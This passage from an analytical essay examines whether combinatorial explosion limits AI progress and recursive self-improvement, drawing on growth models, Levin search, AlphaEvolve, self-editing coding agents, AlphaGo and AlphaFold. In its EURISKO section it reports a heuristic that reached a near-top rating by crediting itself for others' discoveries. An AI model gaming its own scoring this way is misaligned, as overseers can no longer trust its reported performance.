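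This shows that the number of successes is manageable, but rejecting the failures may take much more work. Suppose a quick check wrongly approves one bad recipe in a million. When the 41st ingredient arrives, researchers have 1.1 million bad recipes to test in detail. When the 51st arrives, they have 1.1 billion. To keep the workload constant, the quick check's error rate has to halve with each new ingredient.

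Rejecting recipes by a quick check also conflicts with the assumption that recipes are independent draws. If they were independent, cooks could not learn from the recipes they had tested which others to reject. People can dismiss chicken ice cream because a recipe's value depends in partly predictable ways on its ingredients. Jones leaves correlated draws for future research, but thinks his result would probably survive if the correlation between recipes falls off quickly.

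Correlation can help a great deal. In the extreme case, each ingredient raises or lowers productivity by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the recipe. Cooks can then test the ingredients one at a time and keep the good ones, as with the clicking lock in Simon's example, so 300 ingredients need about 300 tests. The best recipe still improves roughly in proportion to N, but the improvement comes from good individual ingredients rather than from the number of combinations.

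Jones's other main reply is that the model fits data on innovation. With Kortum's power-law tail, each new idea is a large improvement, so a constant flow of ideas is enough for exponential growth, but with thinner tails the improvements are small and the number of new ideas has to keep rising. The US Patent Office granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain part of this increase, so Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which are unlike earlier patents but related to later ones. Their annual number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980.

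These figures are evidence against a constant flow of new ideas, but only weak evidence that anyone evaluates 2^N recipes. The trend would look similar if a growing number of researchers each had a steady number of small ideas, however they found those ideas. Jones also notes that research teams are getting larger and that patents now combine more technologies. He suggests that finding the best recipes may require larger teams. If so, evaluation is getting harder, as sceptics would expect.

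### AI as a predictor of useful combinations

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) include the ability to search combinations as a variable in their growth model. They treat AI as a technology for predicting which combinations will be valuable. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company that uses deep learning to pick out promising drug molecules for laboratory study.

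In their model, a researcher who has access to a ideas can form M = 2^a combinations. The number of discoveries is proportional to

(M^q − 1) / q,

where q is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the researcher can search a large space. As q approaches 0, this expression approaches ln M, and discoveries increase only in proportion to a. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to starting from a combination that works and changing one element at a time. Bremermann's paired genes show how such a search can get stuck. A higher q means that the researcher can search more of the space, including combinations whose elements interact.

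The table gives the value of the expression for different numbers of accessible ideas.

| Accessible ideas | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 30 | 2,046 |
| 40 | 28 | 150 | 2.1 million |
| 100 | 69 | 10,230 | 2.3 × 10^15 |

If q settles at any positive value, however small, the growth rate eventually increases without limit, because even M^0.1 is exponential in the number of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that q falls to zero as knowledge grows. Under that assumption, a new AI technology that raises q speeds up discovery for a while but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

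The paper gives two reasons for its assumption. One is that unlimited increases in the growth rate would break any reasonable growth model, which is a reason of convenience. The other is that the complexity of a growing search space will eventually overwhelm any discovery technology. This is the sceptics' claim, which the paper assumes without testing. So the model is useful for locating the disagreement, which is over whether q stays above zero, but not for resolving it.

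In the model, AI permanently raises the long-run growth rate if it improves access to existing knowledge. A researcher can use A^p of the A ideas in the world, where p is less than 1, and the long-run growth rate is proportional to 1/(1 − p). If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and they never duplicate one another's work, raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the growth rate from 2% to 4%. Agrawal and colleagues had search tools for scientific papers in mind. A language model trained on much of the scientific literature plausibly raises p more than those tools did.

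Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later modelled the testing itself in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. In the search they describe, a predictive model ranks the candidates and researchers test them in that order. If one compound in 1,000 works, testing them at random takes about 500 tests on average. A ranking that puts the right compound among the first ten reduces this to ten at most. Although better prediction means fewer tests for each success, their paper *Superhuman Science* shows that it can increase or decrease the total demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation.

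### Testing in AI research

Oettl (2026) divides innovation into four stages in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a set of slides for a research symposium: choosing a question, finding an idea, producing a design and testing it. Each stage involves a combinatorial search. In drug discovery, there are about 10^60 drug-like molecules, and AI can screen billions of candidates. Clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, so testing has become the bottleneck.

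He argues that software is different because testing is digital too. An AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without waiting for a physical experiment. This suggests that AI research could benefit from recombination more than drug discovery does. But combinations that show their value only in very large models still need slow and expensive tests.

Oettl's formula understates this problem because it multiplies the productivities of the four stages together. In the formula, making design ten times as productive makes research ten times as productive, however slow the tests are. This leaves out the bottleneck he describes, which arises because the times spent on each stage add up. In the earlier example of a project with one month of thinking and two of waiting for an experiment, even instant thinking made the project only 1.5 times as fast.

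Oettl also reports a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so the comparison doesn't establish how much AI helped. The narrower range of topics may be a problem for the recombination argument. Prediction works best where data is plentiful, which favours combinations of familiar ingredients. In Jones's model, long-run growth requires new ingredients, so an AI that only found better recipes using existing ingredients would eventually run out of improvements.

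## Whether the search for better methods is itself explosive

A better method can remove a combinatorial explosion, but someone has to find it first. Methods are programs, there are 2^n programs of n bits, and almost all of them are useless. A sceptic can therefore accept that reformulating a problem works and still argue that searching for the reformulation takes the same exponential amount of computation. The positions disagree most directly on this point. If meta-level reasoning (reasoning about how to solve problems) takes as much computation as blind search, a self-improving AI gains little from it.

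### Running every program at once

In 1973 Leonid Levin described universal search, a method that searches through all programs. Marcus Hutter explains it in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by starting with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either produces the answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Universal search does the same with every possible program. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^−l of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth, and the computer checks each answer as it appears.

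Suppose a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), universal search then takes at most about

2^(l+1) × t

steps. The factor 2^(l+1) doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If some unknown program solves a problem in n² steps, universal search also takes a number of steps proportional to n². For problems with answers that are quick to check, its growth rate is already as good as that of any method people or machines will ever discover.

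The constant factor makes universal search useless in practice. The factor is about two million for a 20-bit program, but about 10^241 for a 100-byte program, which is roughly the length of a sentence. If brute force takes 2^n steps and the 100-byte program takes n², universal search beats brute force only once n passes about 820, when each needs about 10^247 steps. Hutter's algorithm, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces most of this factor with a fixed delay for searching through proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *The New AI* that this delay may also be huge.

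The sceptic is right about blind search. Its running time grows exponentially with the length of the method instead of the size of the problem, which helps only because a method, once found, works on every later instance. But a searcher can use prior knowledge to favour some programs over others. Schmidhuber states Levin's result in a more general form, in which the searcher starts with a probability P for each program and the slowdown is about 1/P. Blind search gives a particular 800-bit program a probability of 2^−800. With a library of useful routines, a searcher might describe the same program in 40 bits, which would reduce the slowdown to about a trillion. If a searcher had learned to give such programs a probability of one in a thousand, the slowdown would be about a thousand.

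These probabilities add up to at most 1, so better guesses about some programs mean worse guesses about others. *The program is still there* (2026) proves something similar for a system that looks for the program that generated a sequence. The system works out part of each program's structure in advance, but this avoids an exponential search only by making some short programs impossible to find.

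### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, whose best-known versions David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, are the extreme case of this trade-off. If every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates is counted equally, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average.

Suppose there are four candidates, A to D, and each is either good or bad. There are 16 possible assignments. If a searcher tests A and finds it good, eight assignments remain, and B, C and D are each good in exactly four of them. The searcher has learned nothing from A about where to look next, so a clever rule for choosing the second candidate does no better than choosing at random.

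A program that chooses a search method and then runs it is itself a search method, so the theorem covers it as well. If every assignment were equally likely, reasoning about which method to use would be worthless.

The average over all possible problems consists almost entirely of problems that nobody has. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million candidates, and about 2^1,000,000 ways to label every candidate good or bad. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1001 of those labellings, and nearly all the rest have no short description. Real problems come from physical processes, other people's designs and evolution. These tend to produce similar results for similar candidates, and parts that interact weakly, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

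This explains how better methods are possible, but not how much better they can get or how hard they are to find. Searching for better methods is only worthwhile if there are patterns in which methods work, as well as patterns within each problem. Some patterns of the first kind clearly exist. Breaking a problem into parts, for example, helps in planning, theorem proving and opening defective safes.

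### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, goal and code, then searches systematically for such a proof. As soon as it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may change the proof searcher itself. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to look for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck as Bremermann's one-gene-at-a-time evolution did.

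That optimality is relative to what the machine can prove, and finding the proofs again requires a long search, because the proof searcher uses a variant of universal search. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "humans will not find one either". This holds for rewrites that come with a proof, but programmers improve software every day by testing changes, hardly any of which come with one.

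*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a change that nobody could prove useful in advance. Extra tools for searching and testing code seem likely to help an AI system that writes software, but a tool that suits one setup may confuse the system in another. The paper replaces the proof with a test, which removes the need to search for a proof but allows errors, since a change can pass the test and still do harm later.

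### Whether improving the improver is special

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the meta-level on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Evolution produced brains, Yudkowsky argued, but its own way of searching hardly changed. People then invented writing and science, which improved their thinking, but they couldn't redesign their brains. He argued that an AI that rewrites the code it thinks with would not have this limit, and each improvement would speed up all the later ones.

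Hanson answered with a historical test. If changes to the process of improvement are so powerful, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He counted three big accelerations, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and judged them to be similar in size. Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the first, which brought culture, should be by far the largest, and it credited the next two to writing and scientific thinking. Hanson thought writing did not explain the growth from farming, because few early farmers could write and what scribes wrote did little for crops. He credited the growth from industry to networks of specialists, which became possible once the economy was large and dense enough. He accepted that changes to the process of improvement are probably more powerful than other innovations, all else being equal, but by much less than Yudkowsky expected.

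Hanson also raised the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted his team to build tools that would make it better at building tools. No explosion followed. Yudkowsky replied that the tools sped up only a small part of the work, while the team's brains did the rest no faster than before.

Yudkowsky's reply is fair, and it applies to all of Hanson's evidence, since no improver in history has been able to rewrite itself completely. But this also means that no historical evidence supports Yudkowsky's own claim. They disagree about how much of itself an improver must be able to rewrite before the gains compound, and experiments on AI systems can begin to measure that.

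Walsh has a different objection, which he considers one of the strongest against a singularity. He argues that being good at a task is not the same as being able to improve at it. Deep learning made computers much better at recognizing speech and objects, but people, not speech recognizers, improved deep learning. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over a century.

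This is a good answer to anyone who infers self-improvement from high test scores. It doesn't directly address Good's argument, because Good's machine is better than people at designing machines, which is the skill in question. Walsh would have to show that machines can't acquire this skill, or that it stops improving soon after they do.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build such a skill in the 1970s. His first program, AM, started with about a hundred basic mathematical concepts and some 240 heuristics for modifying them and judging what was interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its discoveries then tapered off. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics stayed the same while its new concepts grew less like the ones he had written them for.

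So Lenat wrote EURISKO, which treated heuristics as concepts too. A heuristic could modify other heuristics or itself, and the program rated each one by how useful its results were. Its best-known success was in a war game where players design a fleet on a fixed budget. EURISKO's fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships won the US championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a new design.

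Lenat looked through the program's results about twice a day, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. One of the bad heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible rating without improving the program's work. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

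Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later attributed the early successes to the way AM stored concepts, as very short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. As the programs got longer, such changes mostly produced nonsense, which is another instance of the exponential cost of program length. EURISKO's more elaborate way of writing heuristics postponed the problem, but Lenat came to believe that the program had too little knowledge of the world to go much further. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

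Yudkowsky's explanation in 2008 was that EURISKO's improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements. A simple sum makes this precise. If an initial gain of one unit makes k further units possible, and each of those makes k more possible, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With k = 0.5 the total is 2, with k = 0.9 it is 10, and at k = 1 or more there is no limit. A loop that fizzles out can still multiply the first gain several times over. EURISKO is evidence that k was below 1 for one program on the computers of the early 1980s, and most of the evidence comes from Lenat's own accounts.

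### How often algorithms improve

People searched for better methods long before machines could help, and their results are a rough guide to how hard the search is. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, each made up of exact algorithms for a single problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it had a lower worst-case growth rate, and found an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm.

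Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because a new method no longer took exponential time. One example is the problem of arranging a search tree so that the most frequently used items are quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and other researchers reduced it to n log n the same year. For 1,000 items, the obvious method would never finish, the n³ method takes a billion steps, and the n log n method takes about 10,000.

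In 31% of the families, the first algorithm discovered took exponential time or longer. Sherry and Thompson found that 7% of cases went from exponential to polynomial time in one comparison, and they put the group with exponential speed-ups at 14%. So roughly a quarter to a half of the explosive problems stopped being explosive. That share is surprisingly high, but the sample may overstate it, since textbook authors may prefer problems with a good algorithm to teach.

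The rest may have done better than the count suggests. Sherry and Thompson score a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because both are too slow at the problem sizes they consider. Even halving the exponent, as perfect alpha-beta pruning does, would not count. They also leave out approximate methods and heuristics, which make up most of AI.

Some families stopped improving because their growth rate could fall no further. Finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum took n³ steps in 1977 and n steps by 1982. Just reading the list takes n steps, so no method can have a lower growth rate. Such cases may partly explain why improvements became less frequent after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known. But Sherry and Thompson also suggest that the easy discoveries may be gone, as the sceptics would expect, or that researchers have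 turned to approximate methods.

Another possibility is that people find algorithms partly by brute force. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Overcoming Bias, suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but researchers can explore most of them only when hardware improves. If this is right, AI systems that search for methods will also need more and more computing. The post makes the testable prediction that algorithms that run on many processors at once should keep improving as before, while those that depend on the speed of one processor should improve more slowly than they used to, because that speed has been rising more slowly.

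### Old solvers on new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) directly compares better methods with better machines. Fichte and his colleagues ran three SAT solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number solved.

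| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of new methods therefore helped slightly more than twenty years of new hardware. If we instead count every formula that at least one solver in a group solved, the new solvers on the old machine and the old solvers on the new machine tie at 124.

New hardware alone added 27 formulas to the number solved and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138. The oldest solver, Grasp, went from 73 to 76 on a computer two decades newer, while the newest, MapleSat19, went from 77 to 195. Better methods had made additional computing far more useful. The sceptics miss this effect when they hold the method fixed and calculate what faster computers will achieve.

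The numbers depend on the formulas tested, though. Fichte and colleagues chose a set that was within reach of old solvers but still challenging for new ones, and they warn that the result may not hold for other sets. They also suspect that developers had tuned some of the new solvers to modern hardware, which would exaggerate the combined effect. None of these gains removed the exponential worst cases.

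### AlphaEvolve

In all of that work people did the searching. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system that automates much of the search. The user supplies an initial program, which can be very crude, and another program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model with some of the better candidates so far to generate changes to the code. It runs and scores each new version, adds it to a database and repeats the cycle.

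The language model supplies P, the searcher's initial guess about which programs are worth trying. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, whereas DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions. This makes it practical to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing a single candidate, where FunSearch could allow at most 20 minutes on one processor. Three thousand tests of 100 hours take about as much computing time as a million tests of 20 minutes, so better guesses made it practical to work on problems with longer tests, without necessarily reducing the total computing.

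The scores also help, like the clicks in Simon's lock. AlphaEvolve can build up an improvement one change at a time if each change raises the score by itself, but not if several changes only work together.

Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. Others have since got similar results without Google's resources. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

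AlphaEvolve also improved the training of the models it runs on. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it sped up one important operation in the Gemini models by 23%, which cut training time by 1%, and shortened this sort of engineering from weeks to days. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers regularly used it to help design the company's next AI chips, and that it had found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, work that had previously taken people months.

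This is a very weak form of recursive self-improvement. If a 23% speed-up saves 1% overall, the operation took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than about 5%. If AlphaEvolve could find a further 1% saving in every round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Saving engineers' time may matter more, because it applies to many projects.

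People also do part of the meta-level work themselves. They choose the problem, write the scoring program and decide whether the system should search for a solution, a rule that constructs solutions or an algorithm that searches for them. The best choice depends on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

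### Programs that edit their own improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user gives it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed the machine to test changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, an agent examines its own failures on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. Any new version that can still edit code joins an archive, and every version in the archive has some chance of being picked to produce the next one.

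After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. These changes also helped models that the search hadn't used, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose success rate rose from 19% to 59.5%.

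Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the improving stayed the same. Its gains tapered off quickly, which supports Yudkowsky's view that improving the improver matters. The archive mattered too. A search that always built on the latest version did worse overall, and the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

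However, the language model itself never changed, and the best agent still fell short of the best commercial ones. The design also avoids Walsh's objection instead of answering it. Editing its own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself, which would not be true of an agent that got better at an unrelated task such as writing poetry.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. They point out that if a higher-level program is added to improve the improver, that program needs another above it, and so on without end. They instead put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can edit all of itself. They ran it on predicting whether conferences would accept papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot, then moved the resulting agents to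 a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

The outcome is the best available test of Walsh's distinction. After 50 rounds on the new task, agents with the transferred improver had improved their score from 0 to 0.62. Those with only the transferred task skills gained 0.10, and those with neither gained nothing. Skill at a task and skill at improving were different things, as Walsh said, but the system's skill at improving had itself improved, and it carried over to a task the system had never seen. Part of the gain was trivial, since the starting agent scored 0 only because it failed to give its answers in the required format.

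The advantage didn't last, either. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, agents with the transferred head start reached 0.64 and agents that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The transferred agents had already scored 0.63 after 50 rounds in the earlier test, so running four times as long added almost nothing. The new system could edit more of its own improvement process than the Darwin Gödel Machine could, but it did only about as well on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the language model, the tasks and the evaluation method fixed, and any of these could account for the levelling off.

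Such a loop seems to work only if the model is good enough. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier system, STOP, in which an improvement program repeatedly rewrites itself. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The same paper reports a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which automatically evolving the code around a model did not consistently beat simpler ways of using more computing to answer each question, given equal feedback and computing. The simpler methods themselves have steeply diminishing returns. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 34 such methods in which the best gain was 7.1 percentage points for about 20 times the computing, or 1.6 points per doubling.

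Evaluation may be the most serious obstacle at the meta-level. Researchers can test whether an agent codes better by giving it a set of tasks, but to test whether it is a better improver, they have to let it make improvements for many rounds and see how good the results are. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting gains as recursive only if successive inherited changes keep making later improvement better. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Comparing ten possible improvers, with five runs each to average out luck, would take 100 weeks of running time. Comparing ten ways of inventing improvers in the same manner would take 5,000 weeks.

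The amount of testing in this example therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of 50 with each level. More computers would finish the tests sooner but wouldn't reduce the total computation. An indicator that takes less computation would reduce it, and researchers are looking for one. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on all of an agent's descendants to decide which agents to develop further. Hyperagents judge the improver only by the task scores of the agents it produces, so they need no separate test for each level. Indirect scores can go wrong, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic shows.

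## What AI systems have done in very large search spaces

Programs that rewrite their own code have a short record, but AI systems have worked for longer on other problems with enormous search spaces. In several cases, researchers have measured how much search can be replaced by learning and what resources each further gain requires.

### Go with and without search

Go has about 200 options per turn and a game lasts around 250 turns, so there are roughly 10^575 possible games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

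Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program chooses a move. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program then runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. At every step it picks the move with the highest value of

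Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times simulations have tried it. If two moves have the same Q, but the network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001, the program will try the first about 500 times before it tries the second.

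The probabilities reduce the number of moves the program considers, and the evaluations let it assess each line without playing to the end of the game. During training it ran 1,600 simulations per move, whereas an exhaustive search of one move and one reply would cover 40,000 combinations.

The search also trains the network. Its results usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do, so training adjusts the network to match the search results. Training also teaches the network to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games, or about two trillion simulations if the games lasted 250 turns. The network can use what it learned from those simulations in every later game.

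Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared several programs at five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 | 4,858 |
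| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points. On this scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, and by the same formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Judging by the speed of the smaller network, the full program probably ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations per move. Each tenfold increase in search therefore added around 500 points on average.

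Learning did not remove every weakness. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later trained a program to exploit KataGo, a very strong Go program of the same type. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat their program. A system can be superhuman in the positions that normally arise and still play very badly in others.

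### Trading search for training in Hex

Nobody knows how far AlphaGo Zero is from perfect play. In Hex, researchers can measure a program's distance from perfect play on boards up to 9 × 9, because a program called MoHex plays perfectly at those sizes. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero's method.

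The computing needed to learn perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, while the search space grew far faster. Each cell can be empty or hold either player's token, so an n × n board has 3^(n²) possible arrangements, though not all of them can occur in a game. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells and multiplies the number of arrangements by about 129 million, but learning kept the computing needed from growing anywhere near that much.

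However, a sevenfold increase per step is still exponential growth. If computing power doubled every year, the largest board on which a program could learn perfect play would grow by one step every 2.8 years, which is the linear progress that sceptics predict. Andy Jones's program needed just under three hours on one graphics card for the 9 × 9 board. If the trend continued, a 19 × 19 board would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card, but nobody has tested it that far. A program also doesn't have to play perfectly to beat every human.

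Until play became perfect, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points to a Hex program's rating, and a program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on how strength is measured. The rating rises only with the logarithm of computation, but a 500-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, which is more than the increase in computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds that Connect Four and Pentago have similar rates to each other, but that these differ from the rate it calculates from the Hex results. It suggests that the type of game or the design of the network may explain the difference.

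Andy Jones also measured how far training can replace search. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computing in training allowed a program to use about 15 times less search during play, with no loss of strength. The limit was a program that looked at a single position per move. Suppose training costs T and all the games a program will ever play cost S. The extra training pays for itself when

10T + S/15 < T + S,

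which means that S is more than about 9.6 times T. An owner who plans to use a program heavily should therefore train it for longer, while for a few games it is cheaper to search.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Andy Jones that the two-thirds rule matches a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A program might be picking the best strategy from a pool that grows with its computing, much like the economist Charles Jones's search for the best recipe. Andy Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. He also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight, but there were none. The networks reduced the search gradually, unlike the colouring argument for the mutilated chessboard, which eliminates it in one step.

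### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids has about 10^300 possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion per second would take more than 10^279 years, yet proteins often fold in seconds or less. This contrast became known as Levinthal's paradox.

Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random, because interactions between nearby parts of the chain form quickly and guide the rest of the folding. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that even a small energy penalty for locally wrong arrangements would reduce the folding time to a realistic length. The penalty works like the clicks in Simon's lock, because it favors the correct arrangement of each part before the whole chain is correct.

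The size of the space therefore doesn't make folding hard, but folding is provably hard in a standard simplified model, which treats the protein as a string of beads on a grid. Some beads repel water, and the best fold puts as many of those as possible next to one another. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three for the next best method. Its network produced the coordinates directly from the amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms, then refined them over a few passes, without searching through the possible folds.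 The related sequences help because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact.

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Training took less than two weeks on specialised chips, but producing those structures had taken far more effort. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

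AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the final shape of a natural protein with many known relatives. Its accuracy falls when there are few related sequences to compare. It doesn't simulate the folding process or efficiently solve the NP-hard problem of finding the best fold for every possible chain. Naam had used folding as an example of a difficult problem, but AlphaFold solved the version that biologists often needed.

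### Repeated attempts by language models

A language model can search by trying the same problem many times, a method known as repeated sampling. A checker, such as a set of software tests, then picks out a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For one problem, success becomes very likely once k is a few times larger than 1/p. Progress over a set of problems is slower, because p can differ enormously between them. In a set of 100 problems, suppose p is 0.1 for 20 of them, 0.01 for another 20, and 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for 20 each. On average, the model solves about 2 with one attempt at each problem, 15 with ten attempts, 35 with 100 and 55 with 1,000. Each further tenfold increase adds about 20 until nearly all are solved, so the number solved rises with the logarithm of the number of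 attempts.

Real results have followed this pattern over wide ranges. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in real software. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts.

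The gains from further attempts by the same model can also run out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run in the comparison had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI attributes the difference to web search, which no other system in the comparison could use.

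Another way to use more computing power is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Sheryl Hsu, a researcher at OpenAI, told Scientific American that her team had extended this time from minutes to hours while preparing a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with "surprising gains". Longer reasoning can build on partial results, whereas each separate attempt starts from scratch.

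### FrontierMath Tier 4

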